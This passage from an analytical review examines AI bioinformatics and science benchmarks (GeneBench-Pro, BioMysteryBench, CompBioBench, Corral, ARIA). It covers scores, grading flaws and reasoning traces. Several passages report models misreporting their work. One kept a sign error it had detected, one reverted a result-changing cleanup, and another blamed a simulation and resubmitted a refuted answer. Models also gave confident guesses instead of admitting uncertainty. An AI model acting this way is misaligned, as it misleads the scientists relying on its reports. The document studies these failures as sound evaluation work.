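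The reviewers also had access to a full description of each problem's design, and agreeing that an intended solution is reasonable is easier than reaching it independently. A stronger check would be a small version of Silberzahn and colleagues' experiment, in which several specialists receive only the prompt and the files. If they reached the same answer, OpenAI would have direct evidence that the answer is unique, and the benchmark would have the human score it now lacks.

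### Scores by model and reasoning effort

In June 2026 Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, and the Claude and GPT Pro models five times. The scores are pass rates averaged over the 129 problems:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.5% | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 23.3% |
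| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 12.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.9% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored highest, at 31.5% (95% confidence interval 24% to 39%), but its interval overlaps heavily with the standard version's. Among models from outside OpenAI, Opus 4.8 scored highest, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.1%, and the rest scored below 5%.

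More reasoning raises the score of every model in the table, but it doesn't make up for a weaker model. Luna averaged 118,000 tokens per problem to reach 16.5%, while Sol reached 14.4% with fewer than 6,000.

Success rates vary widely between problems. At maximum effort, Sol never solved 59 of the problems and solved 39 at least half the time. It is fairly dependable on some kinds of analysis and useless on others, so its 29% average is a poor guide to its chance of solving any particular problem.

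OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that reviewers estimated a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours and cost thousands of dollars, while an agent's attempt costs several dollars. OpenAI concludes that even partial automation could be valuable. But a scientist with real data has no reference answer to show which attempts succeeded, and checking a plausible wrong answer could take up much of the time saved.

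### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho read the explanations that models gave with their answers and concluded that agents that failed had often noticed a warning sign but treated it as a minor data-cleaning problem, when it should have changed the rest of the analysis.

In one problem, the agent estimates how a gene affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found and removed four faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. Sol checked how each fragment varied with the gene, found that two disagreed with the rest, and excluded those two.

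In one problem from the first GeneBench, the files recorded the effect of a genetic variant in the wrong direction. GPT-5.4 detected the inconsistency and reversed the sign for its calculations, but gave the original, wrong direction in its answer. GPT-5.5 gave the corrected direction. In a cancer problem, GPT-5.4 removed a set of misleading mutations, then put them back when the result changed.

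These cases fit what Wang and colleagues found in failed runs on general tasks, where the trace often contained evidence of the error that no agent acted on. But Li and Ho present selected examples and do not count how many failures follow the pattern. The explanations are also the models' own summaries, which may leave out things they detected or make the work look more orderly than it was. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers, thought instead that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data and "aren't cautious enough about data issues", which sounds more like a failure to detect them. Scoring each decision point separately would help settle this, and Li and Ho say future versions may do so.

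On the first GeneBench, problems with more decision points tended to have lower pass rates, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.22). GPT-5.5 solved one problem with three decision points every time and another with six 75% of the time, but it never solved a prenatal testing problem with four. The difficulty of particular decisions seems to matter more than their number.

### Do simulated problems resemble real ones?

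Li and Ho acknowledge that their simulations don't reproduce the size, missing documentation or peculiar irregularities of real datasets. DRX1 has a few thousand people and four targets, far less raw data than a typical BixBench3 task.

The designers also planted the important anomalies deliberately, whereas many oddities in real data are harmless and part of an analyst's skill lies in deciding which ones to ignore. An agent that treated every anomaly as a clue might therefore do better on GeneBench-Pro than in a laboratory. In the prompts, OpenAI falsely tells agents that the data came from a real experiment, which may discourage them from looking for planted problems. It also tells them that the quality of their reasoning counts towards the grade, although the grader checks only the answers.

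Some of the numbers are unrealistic too. In DRX1, 28% of potential partners are carriers, while only about 0.2% of people are carriers for ABCA12. High rates make it possible to estimate the answer from a small file. They don't make the reasoning wrong, but a geneticist who saw 28% in practice would probably suspect a mistake.

Failures on GeneBench-Pro are still just as informative, because an agent that can't recover an answer from small, tidy files that definitely contain it is unlikely to do better with messier ones. A high score would be harder to interpret and would need support from benchmarks that use real data, such as BioMysteryBench, whose answers come from experiments.

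### A benchmark from the company with the top scores

OpenAI designed the problems, ran the tests and sells the models that scored highest. During development, it used its own models to find and fix weaknesses in the problems. It suspected that this might bias the benchmark against GPT models, since problems they solved easily would have become harder, and such a bias would make their lead more impressive.

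A rough comparison of scores on the two versions shows little sign that the changes penalized GPT models. OpenAI redesigned 54 of the original problems and added 29 new ones. If this process had singled out the weaknesses of GPT models, their scores should have fallen the most. GPT-5.5 fell from 25.0% to 12.0% and GPT-5.2 from 9.4% to 4.9%, roughly half in each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell proportionally more, from 11.2% to 3.1%, and went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 to behind it. Kimi K2.6 fell proportionally less, from 7.4% to 4.4%. The comparison is rough because the available software also changed between versions and the differences between the weaker models are small.

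There could be a bias in the other direction. Li and Ho used AI systems to help design and review the problems. If these were GPT models, the intended solutions may reflect the approaches GPT models tend to take, and other models may lose marks for equally sound alternatives. The DRX1 and cholesterol examples suggest that such alternatives still exist.

Independent testing would help with some of these concerns. OpenAI gave 50 problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but no results appear to have been published. Any future results will not be comparable with the main scores, because these 50 problems are harder than average. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.3% on them and Opus 4.8 scored 4.8%. Rerunning the models also would not reveal a mistake in a reference answer, so outside specialists would still need to see the problems.

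### Later scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported GeneBench-Pro scores of 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score is 3.6 points higher than in June, and OpenAI's main results do not explain the change. The safest comparison is within the September table, where Astra leads Sol by 4.8 points. The table has no scores on this benchmark for other companies' models.

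OpenAI suggested in June that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. The September result makes that look optimistic. Astra's lead over Sol is much smaller here than on Terminal-Bench-Science, as it was on BixBench3. Models' statistical judgement may be improving more slowly than their ability to complete technical work. Or some of the remaining problems may have reference answers that a sound analysis doesn't reach, in which case no model will get close to 100%.

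## BioMysteryBench: real data with answers known from experiments

GeneBench-Pro has known answers because OpenAI simulated its data, but real laboratory data are messier. Anthropic released BioMysteryBench in April 2026 to combine real data with answers that don't depend on anyone's analysis of those data. The answer to each of its 99 questions is a fact such as which gene a laboratory switched off or which virus a diagnostic test found in a patient.

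### Facts settled outside the analysis

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes two sources for its answers. Some answers are conditions the experimenters controlled, such as which gene they removed. Others are facts that a separate method confirmed. For example, a PCR test may have identified the virus in a patient's sample, and the agent must name it from RNA sequences alone. In other questions, the agent must identify which organ a set of cells came from, or which two samples in a set of genomes belong to the parents of a third.

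The agent starts with basic bioinformatics software. It can install more and download reference data, such as genomes, from public databases. Unlike in BixBench3, it can choose its own method, because only the final answer is graded.

This kind of question also avoids much of GeneBench-Pro's trouble with tolerances, because two analysts can disagree about how far a gene's activity fell and still name the same gene.

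### Finding two silenced genes

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an outside test of the leading models, includes an example with sequencing data from 12 samples. The experimenters had knocked down one gene (reduced its activity without removing it) in four samples and a second gene in another four. The last four were controls. The agent knows which samples belong to which group and must identify both genes.

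The direct method is to count the reads from each gene in each sample, then look for a gene whose activity fell in only one group. An indirect method is to look for the effects on other genes. For instance, if many genes that respond to one hormone became less active, the hormone's receptor is a good candidate. This can help when the target gene's own activity fell only slightly.

The direct route is harder than it sounds because it produces false candidates by chance. For a gene that the experiment didn't affect, the probability that all four knockdown samples have lower readings than all four controls is 1 in 70, so about 286 of 20,000 such genes would show this pattern. Treating the other knockdown group as extra controls lowers the probability to 1 in 495, which still leaves about 40 false candidates. The agent must also distinguish the target from genes that became less active because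 the target did.

The question's author has a much easier job. Anthropic required each author to submit a validation notebook, a document with code and results, to show that the signal is in the data. Here, the author would need to check only the two known genes. A 1-in-70 coincidence is fairly good evidence for a gene named in advance, but weak evidence for one picked out of 20,000. So, as Anthropic acknowledges, a notebook can show that the files contain the answer without showing that anyone could find it from scratch.

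Claude Opus 5 got this question right. It inspected the files, adapted the computation to the machine's four processors, measured gene activity, chose its candidates and checked the reads behind them. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time, and Muse Spark followed a weak signal to the wrong genes. So at least two of the three failures involved trouble fitting a large computation into the time available, which is part of the task but has little to do with biological reasoning.

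### Questions that no expert solved

Anthropic gave each question to up to five specialists. At least one specialist correctly answered 76 of the questions, which Anthropic called "human-solvable". No specialist solved another 27. Anthropic removed four of those as faulty and called the remaining 23 "human-difficult".

These labels describe this panel's performance rather than a typical expert's. If each expert has an independent 30% chance of solving a question, all five will fail 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so a different panel would probably solve some of the 23. Anthropic correctly says that its models outperform expert panels on some of these questions, but it selected those questions because the experts had failed them, which gives any model an advantage.

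A question may also have gone unsolved because it has no recoverable answer. Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 5 system card in July 2026 that, after outside feedback, it had removed another nine questions, three human-solvable and six difficult. In total, it has now removed 10 of the 27 questions that no expert solved, and some of the other 17 may still be impossible.

The table lists average accuracies from Anthropic's results, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

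| Model | Questions in use | Human-solvable | Human-difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 36.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90 | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 88.5% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90 | 87.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90 | 83.8% | 49.4% |
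| Claude Opus 5 | 90 | 90.1% | 49.4% |

Part of the rise in scores on the difficult questions comes from removing six of them. If Mythos Preview never solved any of the six, its score on the remaining 17 would be 40%, close to the 42.4% of Opus 4.8. The later gains are also small, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by about half a question.

### Solved once or solved every time

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to analyse the results, and it compared how often models solved each question in five attempts. On the human-solvable questions, Opus 4.6 usually succeeded almost every time or not at all. Of those it solved at least once, it solved 86% four or five times and 9% once or twice. On the difficult questions, both shares were 44%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share solved four or five times fell from 75% on the human-solvable questions to 22% on the difficult ones.

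The 44% figure represents only four questions. A score of 23.5% means that Opus 4.6 gave 27 correct answers in 115 attempts, and the published percentages fit only if it solved nine questions at least once. It solved four of them four or five times, one of them three times, and four of them once or twice. Its result on the difficult set therefore depends heavily on how one counts:

- It solved 39% of the questions at least once in five attempts.
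- It gave a correct answer in 23.5% of all attempts.
- It solved 17% of the questions at least four times in five.

According to an analysis by Mythos Preview, nearly half of Opus 4.6's successes on this set came from paths it found by chance. That share counts questions solved, but most of the 27 correct answers (16 to 20) came from the four questions it solved reliably.

The other four could be lucky guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 18 of the difficult questions at most twice in five attempts. If it had a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, it would get about four of them right at least once, since 18 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 4.1. The chance is higher for guessing an organ and much lower for guessing a gene, so someone would have to read the traces to find out whether the model guessed.

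A scientist who doesn't know the answer could run the agent five times and take its most common answer. This would work well on the dependable questions but would often fail on the others, unless the wrong answers were all different.

An agent that always gives the right answer may still use different methods from run to run. acribbs's blog post *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* cites an Anthropic case study in which models retrieved the same viral dataset in three different ways over three identical runs. BioMysteryBench would not detect this if every run ended with the right answer.

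### Later models and the effect of the test conditions

Vals AI ran 30 models on the benchmark and published the results in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 all scored 79.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.3%. These scores combine the two sets of questions. Only five correct answers out of 270 attempts separate the top five models, so their order means little. Sonnet 5.5 cost $2.95 per question, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.37.

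Opus 5's score is close to the 82% that Anthropic's figures imply for the two sets together. The gap is much larger for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's figures, 80.6% and 41.2%, imply an overall score of about 73%, but Vals AI measured 58.5%. Vals AI ran every model with the same scaffold, default reasoning settings and a four-hour limit per question. It also counted an answer as wrong if a provider's safety filter blocked it. Any of these choices could contribute to the gap.

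Tight token and time limits can lower scores considerably. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 60 of the questions, with at most 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes per attempt. The agent solved 56.7%, but it hit a limit in 61 of 180 attempts. In the first run, it correctly answered 88% of the questions it finished in time, although those were probably the easier ones. The same model averaged about 4.5 million tokens per question in Vals AI's tests.

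Kassis also gave the agent a long description of how an experienced bioinformatician works, and the solve rate fell to 46.7%. The scaffold sent the description again at every turn, so the agent used up its tokens sooner. The workflows that helped on MoSciBench were specific to the task and much shorter.

### Recognising a dataset instead of analysing it

Anthropic read the traces of Opus 4.6 to see how it solved questions that experts could not. In some cases the model drew on its broad knowledge of biology, whereas a person would have had to combine several databases or studies. When it was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. On some of the human-solvable questions, it recognised patterns or sequences that the experts had used software to identify.

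Because the data come from real studies, a model might recognise the dataset and remember what the study was about, rather than use a legitimate scientific skill such as recognising a sequence. The question writers removed identifying labels, and agents are not allowed to look up the original datasets. Kassis searched the agents' commands for database identifiers and search-engine queries, and disqualified any run that attempted a lookup. Vals AI restricted internet access, told its LLM judge to flag cheating, and reports finding none.

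None of these checks would detect something the model memorised in training. Liu and colleagues tested MoSciBench by asking the questions without the data, but that wouldn't help much here, because a question like "Which organ did these cells come from?" contains nothing a model could recognise without the cell data.

More recent data would be a better safeguard. *BioStudyBench* (2026) disables web search and takes its tasks from biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026, after the latest training cutoff that developers reported for the tested models. The models may still have trained on the data or an early draft if either was online before the paper appeared.

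### Identifying a gene without explaining what it does

An agent that names the missing gene has not shown what the gene does or why losing it affects other genes. Anthropic's example of a hard research problem is why the diabetes drug metformin helps only some patients. A 2011 paper linked the response to a genetic variant, but a later trial in people with pre-diabetes found no effect, and an analysis of five groups of patients found a smaller effect than the 2011 paper had. BioMysteryBench could not include this question because no experiment has settled the answer, and the same requirement excludes many of the questions that biologists most want to answer.

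Each question also implies that an answer exists. If the question says that someone knocked down a gene, the agent can name the most likely candidate without deciding whether the data are good enough to support a conclusion. Vals AI had an LLM judge assess the models' final messages alone, and found that when models were wrong, they overwhelmingly gave a confident answer instead of expressing uncertainty. The scoring doesn't discourage this, since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. A version with some unanswerable questions and a penalty for wrong answers would test whether agents can recognize when the data don't support a conclusion.

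### CompBioBench: altered data and missing labels

The drug company Genentech and its parent, Roche, released a similar benchmark, CompBioBench, at about the same time. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* describes its 100 tasks, which cover genetics, gene activity, single cells and machine learning. Some tasks use simulated data or altered real data, and others use real datasets with their labels removed or scrambled. CompBioBench therefore combines the approaches of GeneBench-Pro and BioMysteryBench.

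Agents start with almost no software and must fetch the tools and data they need. Four combinations of model and scaffold had similar overall scores, but the hardest questions separated them more clearly:

| Model and scaffold | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 81% | 69% |
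| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 78% | – |

Opus 4.6 scored 81% on CompBioBench, close to its 77.4% on BioMysteryBench's human-solvable questions. Its lead on the hardest CompBioBench questions is less certain because they are only some of the benchmark's 100 questions.

Altering the data gives some protection against agents recalling answers from memory, because no publication mentions the builders' changes. An agent that found the original dataset could still identify a change by comparing the two versions. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* also warns that people may post records of solved tasks online, and tells entrants to make sure their agents don't use them.

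## Corral: how agents form, test and revise hypotheses

In BioMysteryBench and CompBioBench, the agent receives data from finished experiments, but laboratory scientists usually have to choose their next experiment. The best choice depends on which explanations are still possible. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with Corral, a benchmark in which agents choose their own experiments. They examined how agents reached their answers as well as whether the answers were right. They conclude that current agents can carry out scientific procedures, but that the agents' reasoning can't justify the results.

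### Eight domains, from workflows to hidden structures

Corral's eight domains differ in how much the agent has to work out for itself:

- In four domains, the agent follows a largely known workflow. It simulates materials, places molecules on catalyst surfaces, trains models to predict the properties of materials, or operates a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip.
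- In one domain, it plans how to make a molecule within limits on cost and the number of steps.
- In three domains, it has to discover something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the layout of an electrical circuit from the resistance between pairs of points.

The study covers more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds, ReAct (also used in MoSciBench) and structured tool calling. In structured tool calling, the model sends its tool calls separately from its reasoning, in a format that the software can read directly. Agents could call the model 20 to 40 times per task.

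### Identifying the ions in a solution

In the ion task, the agent gets a limited volume of an unknown solution and must list the positively charged ions in it, such as silver or lead. A simulator calculates the result of each experiment from thermodynamic data. The agent can mix measured volumes of two solutions, filter off any solid that forms (a precipitate) and test it separately, measure acidity, or hold a sample in a flame and note the colour. A flame test uses up 1 mL. The agent can also look up the possible ions, the available reagents, and the typical colours of flames and precipitates. It gets credit only if its final list is correct.

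The easiest version has three to five candidate ions with distinct chemistry, while the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. If any combination can be present, five candidates allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers and 15 allow 32,767. A test with two outcomes can at best halve the number of possibilities, so identifying the ions among 15 candidates would take about 15 perfectly chosen tests. Colours can distinguish more than two outcomes, but the agent still needs most of its tests to rule something out.

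Here is an example from textbook chemistry. Suppose the agent knows that the solution contains either silver or lead, but not both:

| Test | Result if silver | Result if lead |
|---|---|---|
| Add chloride | White precipitate | White precipitate |
| Add ammonia to that precipitate | It dissolves | It remains |

Bayes' rule gives the value of each test:

odds of silver after the test = odds before × P(result if silver) / P(result if lead).

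The likelihood ratio for the chloride test is 1, so a white precipitate does not change the odds. If the ammonia test gives the expected result 95% of the time for either metal, the ratio when the precipitate dissolves is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which turns even odds into a 95% probability of silver.

An agent might first guess that a solution contains silver, add chloride, see a white precipitate and answer "silver". Lead also forms a white precipitate with chloride, so the test could not distinguish between the two. The answer will still be correct whenever the solution contains silver. Grading only the answer would not reveal the flaw in that run, but it would if other runs used lead.

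### Scores by task, model and scaffold

The table gives average scores for some of the tasks, with ReAct first and structured tool calling second:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst surfaces | 100% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Predicting material properties | 73% / 100% | 73% / 53% | 0% / 80% |
| Simulating materials, with a set protocol | 53% / 80% | 7% / 13% | 7% / 60% |
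| Microscope, with all settings given | 100% / 100% | 60% / 20% | 0% / 20% |
| Microscope, with only the goal given | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 40% |
| Circuits | 73% / 73% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 47% |
| Ions, easiest version | 60% / 56% | 6% / 6% | 16% / 16% |
| Ions, hardest version | 28% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| Molecules from spectra, harder version | 39% / 23% | 2% / 3% | 3% / 7% |

Agents generally did worse when they had to form and test hypotheses, but Claude, using ReAct, scored higher on the circuit tasks than on materials simulations with a set protocol. Its score on the microscope, which counts as workflow, fell from 100% to zero when it was given only the goal. Each microscope version is a single task, so the evidence is thin, but a lack of instructions may explain some of the difficulty that Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to hypothesis-driven work.

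### How much depends on the model

To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, the researchers first gave the three models 592 multiple-choice questions about the eight domains. Of these, 417 tested knowledge and 175 tested reasoning. They estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability in the domain, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

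They then used these abilities, together with the task, the scaffold and how detailed the tool descriptions were, to predict success on the benchmark. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The 41.4% figure probably reflects the model's overall ability rather than reasoning alone. The abstract attributes it to the base model as a whole, and the appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning combined, with 41.4% as the lower end of the interval. The effects of knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate with only three models, because their scores on the two tend to rise together.

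The scaffold figure is more misleading because the statistical model estimates one scaffold effect for all three language models, so a large gain for one of them largely disappears in the average. Averaged over all 17 versions of the tasks, GPT-OSS scored 4% in ReAct and 32% with structured tool calling, while Claude went from 53% to 49% and GPT-4o from 22% to 20%. The change of scaffold therefore moved GPT-OSS from far below GPT-4o to well above it.

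Formatting probably explains much of the gain. Ríos-García and colleagues found malformed responses, such as missing closing tags, in 41% of GPT-OSS traces, and they chose not to repair them with software. Claude's results suggest that changing the format makes little difference to a model that can already handle both. But the study didn't test scaffolds that plan, summarise or divide the work between agents, so it can't support the claim in its abstract that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures. A richer scaffold helped Claude considerably on KramaBench, and written workflow steps raised accuracy on MoSciBench.

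### Turning a trace into a graph

To study the reasoning itself, the researchers turned a sample of ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in two passes. In the first, it marked the points where the agent did one of the following:

- stated a hypothesis, meaning a claim that the agent could still revise
- ran a test, meaning any action that seeks scientific information
- received evidence, which includes every result from a tool
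- made a judgement, meaning an interpretation of the evidence
- made a commitment, meaning that it settled on an answer without full support and refused to revise it.

In the second pass, Claude linked these points. A hypothesis can lead to a test, a test produces evidence, and evidence can inform a judgement or contradict a hypothesis. An update links a hypothesis to a revised version of it.

In the silver example, a sound graph might run from the hypothesis "silver" to the ammonia test, then to the evidence that the precipitate remained. That evidence would contradict "silver", and an update would change the hypothesis to "lead". A program searches each graph for patterns like this one and for missing links. For example, it counts a piece of evidence as ignored if no link leads out of it.

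The table gives the share of traces with each pattern at least once:

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis without a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No update in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

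The figures for individual models are uncertain because the table conflicts with a passage in the same appendix, which reports revision after refutation in only 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's. The table's figures fit the overall results much better, so the passage may describe an earlier version of the analysis.

Some of the failures are obvious from reading individual traces. In one, Claude proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. Claude wrote that the structure was wrong, then blamed the simulation for the mismatch and submitted the same structure. In another, it retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time.

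### Problems with counting missing links

It is harder to say how common such failures are. The instructions told Claude to leave out any link it was unsure about, and each omission can make the agent's reasoning look worse. The program also flags a whole trace for a single piece of unused evidence. Suppose a trace contains 15 tool results and the agent uses each one with a probability of 93%. The chance that at least one goes unused is

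1 − 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.66.

An agent that used 93% of its evidence would therefore look almost as bad as the 68% in the study.

Agents are also right to ignore some tool results, such as a message that a file has been saved. This may be why the rate of ignored evidence was highest in the workflow domains, at 82%, and lowest in the hypothesis-driven ones, at 60%. Models with lower rates didn't necessarily score better. Claude ignored evidence in the largest share of traces but had the best scores, while GPT-OSS ignored it in the smallest share and solved almost nothing in ReAct.

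Three experts checked Claude's labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, which shows that the links in the graphs are mostly right. However, the experts appear to have rated only the points and links that Claude had produced, so the check doesn't measure how many links Claude missed. Missed links would affect the counts of ignored evidence and untested claims.

One of the study's examples suggests that Claude missed some updates. While simulating silicon, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file that describes the forces between atoms. The graph records no update, so the researchers present the trace as a belief that never changed. But a later script pointed to a file inside the folder, and the simulation then failed for a different reason, so the agent seems to have corrected its mistake without saying so.

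The paper's example of an untested claim is also debatable. Claude inferred from one spectrum that a molecule contained an acetyl group (a small cluster of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen), then asked for the molecule's mass. The inference is marked as untested in the graph because Claude didn't design a test for it. A chemist might reasonably collect the mass before testing each fragment.

The 26% figure for revision is hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The share of refuted hypotheses that agents went on to change would be more useful, but the study doesn't report it. The study does report unresolved contradictions, which appear in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. On average, they are less common than revision, although the graphs can't include contradictions that neither the agent nor the labeller noticed.

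Even a perfect graph would describe only what the agent wrote, which may be incomplete or too tidy, like the models' explanations in GeneBench-Pro. The agent's choice of experiments is better evidence, because it can't run one without calling a tool. In the ion task, the simulator could compute which lists of ions are consistent with all the agent's results. Whether the agent had enough evidence for its answer depends on whether only one list still fits when it submits, regardless of how careful or detailed its explanation is.

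### Starting from part of a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better with a good start. They took tasks that agents had solved in 20% to 80% of earlier attempts and copied part of an earlier trace into the new agent's history. Some agents received the first one or two steps of a successful run, and others received everything except the last one or two. The software reran the copied tool calls so the experiment was in the right state when the new agent took over. Agents made 15 attempts at each task in each condition.

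When agents trained a model to predict material properties, giving them just one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. On tasks involving ions and molecular structures, early steps did not help, and success rose sharply only when agents received nearly the whole run. Giving agents late steps from a failed run reduced success to 12% or less in these two domains, while success on the material-property task stayed at 40% or more.

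The researchers take this as evidence that better context can't repair the reasoning. But the first two steps of an ion task may just be looking up the reagents and the possible ions, which any agent could do for itself. A nearly complete run contains most of the evidence needed for the answer, so the results may depend on where in the run the useful information appears. The damage from failed runs is more informative, because it suggests that agents struggle to abandon a wrong line of reasoning once it is in their history.

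According to the abstract, the reasoning failures "persist even when agents receive near-complete successful reasoning trajectories". The experiment measured success rates, which improved when agents received these trajectories, and the study doesn't report new graphs for those runs.

The same experiment measured reliability as the chance that all k attempts succeed. For ions and molecular structures, this chance fell below 5% within four to six attempts. A 50% success rate would be enough to cause such a fall, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%, so the fall reflects a moderate success rate rather than a separate weakness. It matters less to someone who can recognise a correct answer, because they need only one of several attempts to succeed.

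### Can a result be justified if the reasoning is poor?

Ríos-García and colleagues draw on the traditional philosophical view that knowledge is justified true belief. An agent that reaches a true answer by ignoring contrary evidence was lucky and may not be right next time. They therefore argue that benchmarks should assess the process as well as the outcome.

The argument is sound as far as it concerns trust in the agent. It doesn't follow that no one can justify the result, because a scientist can test an answer without knowing where it came from. Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time, and an independent test accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is

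(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.86.

The test more than doubles the justified confidence in the answer, and the calculation does not take the agent's reasoning into account. A proof checked in Lean is the extreme case, since it is valid even if the agent found it by trial and error.

How much the process matters therefore depends largely on how much time and money it takes to check a hypothesis. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a laboratory can afford to test only three of an agent's 50 hypotheses, one obvious way to choose them is by the quality of the reasoning behind each.

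That works only if well-reasoned answers are more often correct, and the study doesn't show that they are, because it doesn't compare the success rates of traces with and without the bad patterns for the same model and task. Of the three models, Claude most often revised its hypotheses and tested them in several ways, which fits its higher scores, but it also ignored evidence most often. The traces and scores are public, so someone could run the missing comparison.

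Outcome scores are also more informative than the researchers suggest. Their agents' low scores on the ion and spectrum tasks already show that something was wrong, although the researchers write that such scores "cannot detect these failures". The traces help explain what went wrong.

### ARIA's worlds with unfamiliar laws

Corral uses real chemistry and physics, so an agent may recall facts instead of discovering them. *DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an invented world with its own rules. It was the first virtual environment for testing complete cycles of scientific discovery, and the best agents of the time completed less than 20% of its tasks at the two harder levels. SciGym (2025) uses simulated biological systems, in which agents run experiments to find missing reactions.

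ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) introduced a newer test of this kind. ARIA is a British government agency that funds research. Its benchmark has five virtual worlds, loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it.

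Every model runs in the same scaffold, Albert, which divides the work into roles. An "explorer" makes the first observations. A "theorist" then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a "director" chooses one, and a "technician" carries it out. A "chronicler" summarises old records when they get too long. The cycle continues until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

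GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two in chemistry but every rule in the causal world. Neither model found more than three rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. Scores have risen considerably since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest model tested.

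Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe the scoring in more detail in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*. The scoring is generous because it counts only the best of three runs in each world. A model with a 40% chance of finding each of five rules will average two per run, but about 2.9 in its best run of three. It is also generous because it doesn't penalize false rules, so a theory with three real rules and two invented ones gets the same score as one with only the three real ones. But partly correct rules earn nothing. GPT and Gemini models do the grading, and people have checked many of the results.

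The lack of a penalty for false rules is a serious gap in a test of hypotheses, because rejecting false hypotheses matters as much as finding true ones. An agent in this benchmark has no reason to run the equivalent of the ammonia test if it can list both silver and lead. Rowstron and Chadha plan to add such penalties and to assess the quality of the evidence. They keep the rules secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the available instruments are enough to find every rule.

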